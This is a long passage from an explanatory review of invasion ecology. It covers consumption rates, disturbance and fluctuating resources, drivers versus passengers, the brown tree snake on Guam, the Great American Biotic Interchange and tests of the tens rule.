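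An animal's food intake often follows this equation:

Items eaten per day = aN / (1 + ahN)

- N is the density of food.
- a is the attack rate, meaning the area or volume that the animal effectively clears of food per day when food is scarce.
- h is the handling time, the number of days it takes to catch, eat and digest one item. However much food there is, the animal can't eat more than 1/h items a day.

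On average, the introduced species' maximum consumption was about 33% higher than the native species', with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60%. (The paper's abstract gives 70%, but the pooled ratio in its results corresponds to 33%.) The introduced species' attack rates were about 23% higher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The two measures matter at different prey densities. Suppose a resident and a newcomer both clear one square metre a day, but the resident can eat at most 10 prey a day and the newcomer 13.3. With 100 prey per square metre, the newcomer eats 29% more. With one prey per square metre, it eats only 2% more. Faria and colleagues' results therefore show that newcomers exploit plentiful food better than residents do, but not whether they do better when food is scarce.

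The difference was largest for introduced molluscs, whose maximum consumption was 2.8 times that of native molluscs, and for plant-eaters, at 2.7 times. But each figure comes from nine comparisons in two studies, mostly of two introduced snails tested against one native snail. Fish showed no clear difference. Contrary to what the team expected, the gap was wider in the tropics and subtropics, where communities tend to have more species, than in temperate regions.

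The team had also expected newcomers from unfamiliar genera to have the greatest advantage. Instead, newcomers with native relatives in the same genus consumed about 2.6 times as much as the natives they were tested against, while those from new genera showed no clear advantage. The result is tentative because only eight comparisons involved a shared genus, but it suggests that a newcomer can outdo residents at something those residents already do.

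The studies may exaggerate or distort the general pattern because researchers tend to test species already known to cause trouble, and usually offer one kind of food in a tank, where an animal with a varied diet can't switch to something else. They also measure how much each animal eats without accounting for how many animals there are. A modest eater that becomes extremely common may do more damage than a heavy eater that stays rare.

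By the lowest-resource rule, a newcomer displaces residents that depend on the same food if it can maintain its population on less of that food. Whether it can depends on how much food each animal needs to survive and breed, as well as on how fast it eats, so a newcomer that eats more is not necessarily a better competitor. If the newcomer in the example needed a third more food to raise each offspring, it would breed no faster than the resident when prey were plentiful and more slowly when they were scarce.

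## Does disturbance open settled communities to newcomers?

A newcomer that eats more than the residents when food is plentiful gains little where the residents keep food scarce. But residents can't always keep it scarce, because fire, drought, disease and ploughing kill them, and a wet year or a load of fertiliser can supply more than they can use.

### The theory of fluctuating resources

In *Fluctuating resources in plant communities* (2000), Davis, Grime and Thompson built a general theory of invasion on this observation. They proposed that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused light, water or nutrients increases. That amount is the supply minus what the residents take up. In an invented meadow, it might change like this:

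| Event | Nitrogen supplied per month | Nitrogen taken up | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Fertiliser arrives | 130 | 105 | 25 |
| Digging kills some of the plants | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 130 | 60 | 70 |

In the last row, the two events together free more nitrogen than they would separately, because the surviving plants are already taking up as much as they can.

On this view, a community that uses all its resources is full only temporarily. Davis and colleagues argue that a community's invasibility can change from year to year or even within a year, and they criticise earlier researchers for treating it as fixed. An invasion also requires seeds to arrive while resources are available. That would explain why a community can resist newcomers for years and then suddenly be invaded, and why biologists find invasions hard to predict.

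The theory doesn't require a newcomer to be different from or better than the residents. In the earlier example of the lowest-resource rule, a grass left 3 units of nitrogen in the soil, and a newcomer that needed 4 died out. If a pulse of nutrients raises the level to 6 for a season, that newcomer can grow. Once the grass has brought the level back to 3, the newcomer will decline again, unless it or its seeds survive in the soil until the next pulse. Davis and colleagues think that repeated fluctuations may let it stay, because competition never stays intense long enough to exclude it.

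They also predicted no necessary relationship between the number of resident species and the ease of invasion, since a community with many species can leave a lot of resources unused and one with few can leave almost none. This gave them another possible explanation for the invasion paradox. Species-rich plant communities often grow on poor soils, where nutrients from human activity make the most difference.

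The same kind of event can hinder or help newcomers, depending on its severity. A mild drought leaves newcomers less water, but a severe one kills residents and leaves gaps for newcomers to fill when the rain returns. Davis and colleagues were unsure how far the theory applies to animals, since an aggressive animal may not need unused food to invade.

### Experiments with nutrients, light and water

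Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in poor limestone grassland at Buxton, in Derbyshire, England. In 1990 researchers sowed 18 plots with seeds of 54 species that did not grow there. Within each plot they combined different amounts of fertiliser with different amounts of disturbance, which they repeated every year. By 1995 both treatments had clearly helped the sown species, and each had strengthened the other's effect. All parts of the plots had received the same seeds, so differences in seed arrival could not explain the result. In another experiment, on old fields, researchers separately varied the water supply and the resident plants' use of water. Tree invasion depended on how much water was available.

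These experiments show that unused resources make a community easier to enter, but they don't show that non-native species benefit more than native ones. *Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants* compared native and non-native plants in China and Germany. Extra nutrients or extra light alone helped both groups about equally. Non-natives outgrew natives only when nutrients and light both increased, which often happens when a disturbance clears a patch of ground.

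In another experiment, reported in *Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants*, extra nutrients raised the aboveground weight of invasive plants by 273% and that of the native community by 98%, but did not clearly increase the invaders' share of the total. A pulse of resources can therefore help a newcomer grow without increasing its share of the community. *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species* cites studies in which extra nutrients suppressed introduced plants.

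The timing of the supply matters as well as the amount. *Responses of non‐native and native plant species to fluctuations of water availability* describes experiments in which pulses of nutrients gave non-native plants a larger share of the community than a constant supply did. *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader* tested whether the resident species change this effect, using the shrub *Chromolaena odorata* in 315 artificial communities. Fluctuations had less effect in communities with more species, perhaps because a varied mixture uses up a pulse more quickly. Diversity and fluctuating resources may therefore be parts of the same explanation for why some communities are easier to invade.

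Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, found that a community's efficiency in using resources explained how easily plants could enter it, but not why introduced plants gained more than natives after a disturbance. That advantage came mainly from annuals, which were more common among the available introduced species than among the natives. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different evolutionary histories, or that people tended to introduce species with traits that help after a disturbance.

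### Which disturbances favour newcomers

In *Non-native plant species benefit from disturbance* (2015), Jauni, Gripenberg and Ramula pooled comparisons of disturbed and undisturbed sites. Non-native plants were more diverse and more abundant at the disturbed sites, while native plants showed no difference. Grazing and human activity favoured non-natives more than other disturbances did. Results also varied with habitat, method and study length, but these differed between types of disturbance, so their effects were hard to separate.

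Ibáñez, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing vulnerability and resistance to plant invasions*, collected 506 observations from 214 publications, each comparing high and low levels of invasion in the same plant community. They calculated the size of each difference like this:

Effect size = (performance at high invasion − performance at low invasion) / average performance

For example, if a native grass covers 10% of the ground where invasion is heavy and 30% where it is light, the effect size is −20/20, or −1.

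Disturbance was the most common explanation for heavier invasion, accounting for 205 of the observations. In those cases, native plants mostly did as well or better where there were more invaders. Invaders outperformed them only when the disturbance came from human activities such as pollution and trampling. Wetlands were an exception, since disturbance there strongly harmed the natives. Elsewhere, natives suffered clear losses when the original researchers blamed seed supply or the invaders' competitive strength instead.

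Those 205 observations don't show how often a disturbance leads to an invasion, because Ibáñez and colleagues searched for studies of communities' vulnerability and resistance rather than all studies of disturbance. Only 52 of the observations measured native plants. When the team compared disturbed and undisturbed sites directly, natives and invaders both tended to do better after a disturbance, but results varied widely.

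In 16% of the team's records, invaders were more dominant where there had been no disturbance. One possible reason is that some communities depend on regular fire or grazing and may be harmed when it stops.

### Drivers and passengers

Native plants are often scarce where invaders are abundant. In *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, MacDougall and Turkington (2005) called the invaders drivers if they had suppressed the natives, and passengers if some other change had harmed the natives and left room for the invaders. They tested the two possibilities in an oak savanna, a grassland with scattered trees, in south-western British Columbia.

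Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, describe an area where introduced plants made up 80% to 90% of the vegetation by weight. Two introduced grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, covered most of the ground. But people had destroyed at least 95% of the original habitat and had long prevented fires in the rest.

MacDougall and Turkington mowed the two grasses in some plots, pulled them out by the roots in others, and left the remaining plots alone. If the grasses were driving the natives' decline, removing them should have let the natives recover. After three years, 36 of the 79 other species had not responded or had declined. Some native herbs already growing in the plots increased, but few new perennials arrived, and the natives did not regain their dominance.

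The researchers also sowed native seeds. Some seedlings survived even under thick grass, though more survived where it had been removed, so the natives were scarce partly because too few of their seeds reached the plots. The plants that responded most to the removal were broad-leaved herbs and woody plants, which are the least like grasses, whereas competition for the same resources should have held back the plants most like grasses. MacDougall and Turkington concluded that the grasses were mainly passengers and that the lack of fire was a more important cause.

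Earlier work on the savanna supports the role of fire but also shows strong competition between grasses and native herbs. In *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression in an invaded oak savanna ecosystem* (2004), MacDougall reports that removing the grasses greatly increased the cover of native herbs and burning turned the savanna from mostly grasses to mostly native herbs. These herbs leave less dead material to burn, which makes further fires less likely and allows grasses to return. MacDougall infers that grasses and herbs once alternated, until people suppressed the fires and grasses came to dominate.

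Didham and colleagues prefer to treat drivers and passengers as the ends of a range, with many invaders somewhere between them. In Hawaii, for example, an introduced gecko reduced the numbers of another gecko by eating its insect prey, but only where human changes to the habitat had concentrated the insects. Didham and colleagues also warn that removal experiments can miss a driver, because if an invader has permanently changed the soil or the pattern of fires, removing it will not bring the natives back.

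Even the zebra mussel may not be the only cause of the decline in North America's native mussels. Didham and colleagues cite Gurevitch and Padilla's argument that pollution, harvesting and habitat damage had already reduced or wiped out many of the native populations. The zebra mussel might have done less harm to larger populations.

*Disentangling the impacts of exotic plants and habitat disturbance on native plant richness and abundance* (Golemiec, 2020) tested several causal models against survey data from southern Ontario. The data ruled out the models in which introduced plants were only passengers, with no effect of their own on native plants, but were consistent with some in which both introduced plants and disturbance affected the natives. The best explanation varied among individual species. Surveys cannot show what removing the invaders would do, but these results suggest that neither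 "driver" nor "passenger" fits every case.

### What happens when the disturbance ends

Researchers have tested the effect of disturbance on an animal newcomer, the red imported fire ant. This South American species is abundant in pastures and on roadsides in the southern United States. *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations* (Tschinkel and King, 2013) describes an experiment that Tschinkel and King had begun in a Florida pine forest. At each of five sites, they ploughed some plots, mowed some and left others undisturbed, then added fire ant colonies to some plots of each kind. Fire ants that arrived on their own established themselves mainly on ploughed ground.

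In 2008 King and Tschinkel reported that ploughing greatly reduced native ants even where no fire ants were added. Adding fire ants to undisturbed plots also reduced some native species. But fire ants did not invade undisturbed forest on their own, and the researchers described them as passengers rather than drivers of ecological change.

By 2012, six years after the last additions, the average number of colonies in the plots that had received them had fallen from 10.6 to 2.3, about the same as in most other plots. Many transplanted colonies had probably lost their queens, which explains some but not all of the decline. Colonies also declined in a nearby pine plantation, where fire ants had settled on their own after people disturbed the soil. Tschinkel found 29 colonies there in 1985, and the team found 10 along the same routes in 2012, half of them beside vehicle tracks. Over the same period,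 the number on a stretch of regularly disturbed roadside barely changed, from 27 to 29.

One plot was an exception, going from no detectable fire ants in 2006 to 26 mounds in 2012. Most of the mounds came from colonies that probably had several queens and could multiply by splitting. Habitat recovery may therefore be less effective against newcomers that reproduce this way.

Researchers still dispute the broader conclusion. King and Tschinkel (2006) killed fire ant colonies with hot water to see whether other ants would benefit, and concluded that the fire ants had not been suppressing them. Stuble and colleagues (2013) call the claim that disturbance matters more than fire ants unsubstantiated, and stress that an experiment on fire ants' effects must effectively change the number of fire ants.

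### Newcomers that create the disturbance

Some newcomers cause the disturbances that help them. The best-known example is cheatgrass, a Eurasian annual grass that has spread across the Great Basin, a dry region of the western United States. Native sagebrush and perennial grasses grow there in clumps, and the bare soil between them slows fires. Cheatgrass fills these gaps, then dries out by early summer and leaves a continuous layer of fuel.

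Fire kills most sagebrush, which cannot resprout from its roots and returns slowly from seed. Enough cheatgrass seed survives, or blows in from nearby, for the grass to cover the ground again within a few years. The new growth makes another fire more likely. Balch and colleagues (2013), in *Introduced annual grass increases regional fire activity across the arid western USA*, used satellite records to measure the effect. Cheatgrass dominated about 6% of the region they studied but 24% of the area of its 50 largest fires in the 2000s. Cheatgrass also burned more after wet years, as expected if extra water had produced extra fuel.

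Cheatgrass benefited from human disturbance before it made fires more frequent. In many places, livestock had already eaten away the native perennial grasses that would have competed with it. Some ecologists call such a species a back-seat driver, because it needs an earlier change to get started but then causes further change. Once fires have become frequent, reducing grazing may no longer be enough to bring the sagebrush back.

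Other plants affect fire less, or seem to reduce it. Mack and D'Antonio (1998) describe an acacia introduced to South African fynbos that adds fuel, but moister fuel than the native shrubs provide. Models predicted that the acacia would change fires little in moderate weather and make them more intense in extreme weather. Some other woody invaders seem to suppress fire.

A newcomer can also harm residents indirectly by changing their habitat. Gonzalez and colleagues (2008) modelled an invader that converts the residents' habitat into a form that only the invader can use. The converted habitat gradually degrades, then returns to its original state. If the invader converts habitat faster than the habitat recovers, the residents lose it, even though they and the invader never compete for food.

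### Newcomers that help other newcomers

Elton expected each resident species to make a community harder to enter, which would include introduced species once they had established themselves. Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle questioned this in *Positive interactions of nonindigenous species* (1999). Their literature search found that introduced species helped one another at least as often as they did harm, for example by pollinating flowers, spreading seeds or changing the habitat. They proposed that this could cause an "invasional meltdown", in which each invasion makes further ones easier. But few of the studies had measured whether the help changed population sizes.

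A case from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, provides stronger evidence. Native red crabs eat giant African snails and had kept them out of the forest. Then introduced yellow crazy ants, which feed on a sugary liquid from introduced scale insects, formed huge colonies and killed the crabs. *Invasional meltdown* (Green et al., 2011) estimated that the ants' colonies made invasion by the snails about 250 times as likely. The forest community's resistance to the snails had depended largely on the crabs, so it weakened when the ants, an earlier newcomer, killed them.

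Introduced plants may help newcomers on a much larger scale, because many plant-eating insects can live only on particular plants. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* reports that across 44 land areas, from small islands to continents, the numbers of native and introduced plant species were the best predictors of the number of introduced insects. In another study, the number of plants introduced before 1900 predicted recent insect invasions better than later plant introductions did. The movement of invasive plants between regions also explained the movement of invasive insects much better than trade did.

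Part of this delay of a century or more may come from slow detection. In the United States, introduced insects in the group that includes aphids and stink bugs typically go undiscovered for an estimated 80 years after they establish. The plants also need time to spread. These are statistical patterns, and researchers have rarely tested whether a particular insect could have established itself without a particular introduced plant.

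Such chains can continue through several species. Tree of heaven, from East Asia, is a favoured food of the brown marmorated stink bug. Both now live in North America, and so does a small Asian wasp that lays its eggs in the bug's eggs. Scientists were considering whether to release the wasp against the bug when they discovered that it had already arrived by accident. Each newcomer depends on the one before it but also harms it. An earlier invasion can therefore make a later one easier, while the first invader loses some of its advantage.

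### The fossil record

Mass extinctions are the most extreme disturbances. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, but most stayed small until a mass extinction 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Palaeontologists have long asked whether new groups can displace old ones without such a catastrophe.

Brachiopods and clams are the classic case. Both have two shells, and many species in each group filter food from seawater, but they are only distantly related. Brachiopods were more diverse than clams before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, and clams are much more diverse today. Many biologists assumed that clams had gradually displaced brachiopods because they were better competitors.

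Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway challenged the view that clams gradually displaced brachiopods in *Clams and brachiopods: ships that pass in the night* (1980). They counted the genera of each group through time. Gradual displacement should have made one count fall as the other rose, but the two tended to rise and fall together, both before and after the extinction. The extinction hit brachiopods much harder than clams. Afterwards clams kept increasing, while brachiopods roughly held steady at their new, lower level. Gould and Calloway therefore attributed the reversal to that single event.

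But two groups can compete even while both increase, because good conditions could raise both counts, as with native and introduced plants in the invasion paradox. Liow, Reitan and Harnik (2015), in *Ecological interactions on macroevolutionary time scales*, estimated how fast genera appeared and died out, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. When clam genera died out faster, new brachiopod genera appeared faster, which suggests that clams had been suppressing the evolution of brachiopods. None of five measures of the past environment had a detectable effect on either group. The two studies are compatible if the mass extinction removed most of the brachiopods and competition from clams then limited their recovery.

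Michael Rosenzweig and Robert McCord proposed a general version of this idea in *Incumbent replacement* (1991), using turtles as their example. Early turtles could not pull their heads into their shells. Turtles that could, by bending their necks, replaced them four or five times in different parts of the world, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rosenzweig and McCord suggest that the older species usually died out for reasons unrelated to the newer turtles, and that a new species with a flexible neck was then more likely to evolve and take their place.

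If newcomers can establish themselves only when old species die out, even a superior group can replace an old one no faster than those extinctions occur. If 1% of the remaining old species disappeared every 100,000 years, replacing half of the original species would take about 7 million years. A mass extinction could create as many openings almost at once.

The dog family in North America seems to show faster displacement, without a mass extinction. Two of its three main branches have died out. *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the branches' extinction rates followed changes in climate, body size or the diversity of other carnivores. Competition from other carnivores was the best explanation for the loss of both branches. The competitors included cats, whose ancestors had come from Eurasia,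 so part of this history was a geographical invasion, like the later exchange of mammals between the Americas. But the number of competing species is only a rough measure of competition, and fossils cannot show directly whether one animal took another's food. The older branches also still took millions of years to decline.

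## Are islands easier to invade than continents?

Elton cited remote islands as one reason to think that communities with few species are easy to invade. The idea that islands are easy to invade combines two claims, that newcomers establish themselves more easily on islands than on continents and that they do more harm there. These claims need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. An island might gain a hundred foreign plant species and lose none of its own. Or nearly every foreign predator might fail to establish itself on an island, but the one that succeeded might wipe out half the birds.

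### Success rates of birds and mammals

Birds are a good test of the first claim, because people released many species on purpose and often recorded the failures as well as the successes.

Successful bird introductions are concentrated on islands, but people also released more birds there. Comparing success rates instead of totals removes that problem but leaves another. As Blackburn and Duncan (2001), in *Establishment patterns of exotic birds are constrained by non-random patterns in introduction*, point out, people did not choose the species or the places at random. Suppose that hardy species establish themselves in 80% of attempts and delicate ones in 20%, wherever people release them:

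| | Hardy species released | Delicate species released | Species established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
| Mainland | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |

The islands' success rate is more than twice as high, although no bird has a better chance there.

Sol (2000), in *Are islands more susceptible to be invaded than continents?*, avoided this problem by comparing how the same species fared in both settings, using two pairs of places. Of 43 species released in both New Zealand and mainland Australia, 16 succeeded in both, 19 failed in both and 8 had mixed outcomes. New Zealand was the easier place in 5 of those 8. Of 35 species released in both Hawaii and the mainland United States, 15 succeeded in both, 7 failed in both and 13 had mixed outcomes. Hawaii was the easier place in 7 of those 13. Elton would have expected islands to be easier, but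 they were easier in only 12 of the 21 mixed cases, close to an even split. With so few cases, Sol could have missed a modest advantage for newcomers on islands, but a large one is unlikely.

In *Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds*, also from 2001, Blackburn and Duncan modelled all known historical introductions of birds, allowing for differences between species and between regions. Success did not depend on whether the birds were released on an island or a mainland, or on how far from the equator they were released. Sub-Saharan Africa and Central and South America, two of the regions richest in species, were among the easiest to invade. Birds did better if they were released near their native latitude, if they were released within their native region, and if their native range was large. Blackburn and Duncan conclude that a suitable climate and habitat mattered more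 than resistance from resident species.

The analysis lacked figures for how many birds people released at most sites, and larger releases generally have a better chance of success. If people released larger flocks on continents, the analysis could have missed an advantage for newcomers on islands. Sol could compare releases in New Zealand and Australia, and found no significant difference in how many birds of each species people released.

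Other studies of birds and mammals also give the claim little support. Cassey (2003) found that success did not differ consistently between islands and mainlands across bird families or regions. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, calculated that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds established themselves, averaged across islands and continents. Success was not significantly related to the size of the island or continent, but Jeschke also lacked data on how many animals were released.

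### Why remote islands have more introduced species

The pattern is different for plants. Sax and colleagues estimated in 2002 that islands have about twice as many established foreign plants as mainland areas of similar size and native richness. But that estimate counts only the plants that succeeded, and biologists rarely know how many failed.

Moser, Lenzner and colleagues (2018), in *Remoteness promotes biological invasions on islands worldwide*, compared lists of plants, ants, reptiles, mammals and birds across 257 tropical and subtropical islands, accounting for each island's area, climate, range of elevation and income per person. Islands farther from the mainland had fewer native species, as biologists would expect if few species can cross a wide sea. But they had more established introduced species in every group except birds.

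More frequent arrivals could produce the same pattern, but Moser and colleagues think this is unlikely. More remote islands import less, according to World Bank trade data, so they should receive fewer stowaways. The pattern also holds for ants, which people rarely introduce on purpose. However, the trade figures are recent, and people carried many species to islands long before anyone kept such records.

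Moser and colleagues argue instead that more remote communities resist newcomers less. Few species reach a distant island on their own, and large predators, large plant-eaters and diseases are especially likely to be missing. A newcomer therefore meets fewer enemies and is more likely to use resources in a way that no resident does. The residents may also have lost their defences against animals and chemicals they no longer meet.

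This evidence conflicts less with the bird studies than it seems to, because birds were the exception in Moser and colleagues' data. They were the only group for which the team knew how many species people had introduced, and neither the number of bird species introduced nor the number established changed with distance from the mainland. The team suggests that the native birds of remote islands may be less species-poor than other native groups, and that songbirds there often use a wide range of resources, leaving little for newcomers. Jeschke's result for mammals doesn't contradict the pattern either, because a large island can be remote and a small one can be close to the coast.

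*Invasibility of tropical islands by introduced plants* (Daehler 2006) compared plant invasions in four island groups. Susceptibility to invasion was correlated with the number of indigenous species, meaning natives that also live elsewhere. Daehler suggests that, among islands with similar climates and habitats, this number may predict invasions better than physical distance does, because it reflects how isolated the island's plants have been. Hawaii was more heavily invaded because more foreign plants got through the earliest stages of invasion there, growing wild at least occasionally, and the difference persisted through the later stages.

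### Why newcomers can do more harm on islands

The absence of some groups of species makes an island easier to enter, and it also makes the residents more vulnerable. Where no mammals hunt, a bird risks little by nesting on the ground. Over many generations, birds there can lose their wariness and their ability to fly, because both use time and energy that could go into breeding. Like the cichlids of Lake Victoria, they may then have no effective response to a new predator.

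Small ranges also put island species at greater risk. If a predator wipes out a widespread continental bird in one valley, survivors elsewhere can recolonise the valley after the predator declines. On a small island, the predator may be able to reach every part, leaving a species that lives only there with no refuge.

Island animals may also breed too slowly to replace their losses. In *Birds and lizards of the Antilles*, Terborgh describes evidence that anole lizards on these Caribbean islands live at higher densities than mainland anoles and have less food each. They grow more slowly, breed later and live longer. This works well while predators kill few adults. But if each adult leaves at most 0.1 surviving offspring a year, any predator that kills a fifth of the adults each year will shrink the population.

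Terborgh concludes that island lizards, and probably island birds, face little predation but intense competition, which should make them good at living on scarce resources. Moser and colleagues cite an opposing hypothesis, that species on isolated islands are weaker competitors because they have met fewer competitors. If Terborgh is right, islands should resist newcomers that compete with residents for food better than they resist predators. That would help explain why so many introduced birds fail on islands while a single predator can be ruinous, but extending the conclusion from lizards to birds is an inference.

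### The brown tree snake on Guam

The best-known example of such a predator is the brown tree snake on Guam, a United States territory of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific. The snake reached the island shortly after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in military cargo. It is a slender, nocturnal climber that eats birds, lizards and small mammals. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response for an invasive species* puts the number of founders at ten or fewer, possibly just one pregnant female.

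The snake spread outwards from the area where people first noticed it, and the farthest point of the island was only about 37 kilometres away. It had certainly reached the north by the early 1980s. Good habitat then probably had more than 100 snakes per hectare, whereas large snakes elsewhere average about two. University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) reports that some areas still have up to 30,000 per square mile, or about 116 per hectare.

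The snake eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding bird species, including 10 of the 12 that lived in the forest. It left the other two forest species very scarce and contributed to the loss of several native lizards and bats. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) reports that birds with large bodies or large clutches lasted longer, although large size seems only to have delayed their disappearance.

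A predator that eats most of its prey normally starves, and snakes across Guam did become much thinner in the early 1980s. But people had also introduced rats, mice, a shrew, several lizards and some birds. These animals kept the snakes numerous as native prey disappeared, so the last native birds were still in danger even when they were scarce. Cats, dogs and pigs killed some snakes, but too few to limit the population.

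The neighbouring islands of Rota, Tinian and Saipan have a similar climate and the same kind of forest but, as far as biologists know, no established population of the snake. Their bird populations are still relatively healthy, which makes it hard to blame the losses on typhoons or another regional cause.

The damage has spread beyond the animals that the snake eats. Birds are the main seed carriers for around 70% of the forest's roughly 45 native tree species, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* (2017) reports an estimate that new tree growth may have fallen by as much as 92%. Other species have not fully taken over the birds' roles. *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds on a Landscape Level* notes that no introduced insect-eating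 bird has established itself in the forests.

Biologists have wondered how so few founders avoided the usual effects of inbreeding. Researchers from Buffalo and the US Geological Survey read longer stretches of the snake's DNA than earlier methods allowed. They found more than 19,000 places where segments were duplicated, deleted or rearranged, mostly in genes for immunity and smell. This variation may have helped the snakes adapt, but the team can't yet tell whether it existed before the snakes reached Guam.

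The Guam kingfisher disappeared from Guam, where it had no refuge, but people have now released some on Palmyra Atoll, south of Hawaii. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* reports that the species is living and breeding in the wild for the first time in nearly 40 years.

### When North and South America joined

Continents can also be invaded, as the spread of cheatgrass, prickly pear and zebra mussels shows. The largest test, the Great American Biotic Interchange, happened long before people began moving species. South America had no land connection to another continent for almost 30 million years, until the Isthmus of Panama joined it to North America about 3 million years ago. Some animals had already crossed by then, but most crossed afterwards.

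At first the exchange of mammals was fairly even. But by the Pleistocene, which began 2.6 million years ago, about half of South America's mammals were of northern origin, while southern mammals remained a small minority in the north. An older explanation was that northern mammals were better competitors or split into more new forms after arriving.

In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) used nearly 20,000 fossil records to test four explanations for the asymmetry. They worked with genera because few of the fossils can be identified to species, and they corrected for the much better fossil record in the north.

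| Possible cause of the imbalance | What the fossils indicate |
|---|---|
| Northern genera crossed more readily | No. The Pleistocene rate was 0.65 crossings per genus per million years southwards and 0.60 northwards. |
| Northern immigrants produced more new genera | No clear difference, though the estimates are imprecise. |
| More of the southern natives died out | Yes. In the preceding epoch, the Pliocene, the rate was 0.32 extinctions per genus per million years in the south and 0.18 in the north. |
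| The south had fewer genera left to send | Yes. By the Pleistocene it had half as many native genera as the north. |

Between the late Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago, and the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52% in South America and 25% in North America. Genera then crossed at similar rates in both directions, but more reached the south because the north had more native genera. Among the larger groups of mammals, Carrillo and colleagues counted 62 immigrant genera in the south, compared with 194 native genera in the north. They counted 19 immigrant genera in the north, compared with 65 native genera in the south. In both directions, the ratio of immigrant genera to native genera on the continent they came from was about three to ten.

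Some northern groups still did better than their numbers would predict. South America had 21 genera of carnivores, such as cats and dogs, compared with about 15 expected in a random selection of northern mammals. It also had 21 genera of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and the ancestors of llamas, compared with about 11 expected. But rodents from northern families had fewer genera than expected.

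Nobody knows why so many southern mammals died out. Southern South America was becoming cooler and drier at the time. In the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck the region. Many of the extinctions probably happened before the largest wave of immigrants, which came after the Pliocene. But the Pliocene lasted 2.7 million years, and Carrillo and colleagues could not date the extinctions precisely enough to rule out a role for earlier arrivals.

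The classic case for northern newcomers outcompeting natives is the extinction of South America's sparassodonts, predatory relatives of the marsupials. One of them had sabre teeth like those of the northern sabre-toothed cats. The sparassodonts vanished by about 3.3 million years ago, after the first northern carnivores had arrived, but their extinction rate began to rise 16 or 17 million years ago, long before any northern carnivore reached the continent.

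Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species*, compared the climates in which the South American species and two northern ones lived. They infer that the southern species probably never met either northern one. It tolerated a narrower range of conditions, so a changing climate may have driven it extinct. Their main comparison uses only 12 fossils of the southern species and 16 of the northern ones, too few to settle the question, but earlier studies also found no signs of competition.

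Carrillo and colleagues consider predation a more plausible way for northern mammals to have harmed southern ones. South America's native hoofed mammals had never lived with cats or dogs, whereas deer had evolved alongside them. That would explain why northern carnivores and their usual prey both flourished in the south, but the team's analysis did not test this explanation. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar 2020), Carrillo adds disease as a possible cause, suspects that several causes combined, and says the story that southern mammals were less competitive is oversimplified.

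The imbalance also depends on the region counted. Today 45% of South American mammal genera descend from northern immigrants. In North America, 37% descend from southern immigrants if Central America is included, but only 10% if it is not. So southern lineages did well in the northern tropics, which have left few fossils. Farther north, southern immigrants, many of them very large, suffered especially heavy losses in a later wave of extinctions.

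### Isolation without water

South America was a continent with a rich fauna, but its mammals, like Guam's birds, had long been separated from certain kinds of enemy. Surrounding water causes such a separation only if it keeps those enemies out. The brown tree snake is native to almost every island from Sulawesi to Guadalcanal. Island Conservation (2026) notes that on islands where snakes and their prey evolved together, neither drives the other extinct.

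Places within continents can be isolated in the same way. Lake Victoria had many species of cichlid and North America had many species of freshwater mussel, but the cichlids had no experience of anything like the Nile perch, nor the mussels of anything like the zebra mussel. A place can therefore be like an island for some newcomers but not others.

*Influence of continental history on the ecological specialization and macroevolutionary processes in the mammalian assemblage of South America* describes frequent land connections between Africa and Eurasia over the past 20 million years, so African mammals have met many more newcomers than South American mammals have. Yet Blackburn and Duncan ranked both regions among the easiest for introduced birds to enter. A history of contact may help residents survive a new predator, but it doesn't seem to stop newcomers from settling.

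## How many arrivals does it take, and how many fail?

Elton thought that far more invasions fail than succeed, and he suspected that resident species were often the reason. But a newcomer can also fail because too few of its kind arrived.

### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of how many newcomers fail is the tens rule, which the British ecologist Mark Williamson developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It holds that about one species in ten (between 5% and 20%) passes each stage of an invasion. Of 1,000 species that people transport, about 100 would escape or be set free, 10 would establish themselves and one would become a pest. The 10% figure was based on an impression that most newcomers fail rather than on a theory.

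The rule's rates are far too low for vertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread. People had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates to the other, so most species never had a chance to invade.

Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek later pooled 102 tests of the rule from 65 publications, for a chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018):

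| Step | Tens rule | Average in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced species that establish themselves | 10% | over 40% |
| Established species that spread | 10% | over 30% |
| Established species that do significant harm | 10% | about 25% |
| Introduced species that do significant harm | 1% | about 16% |

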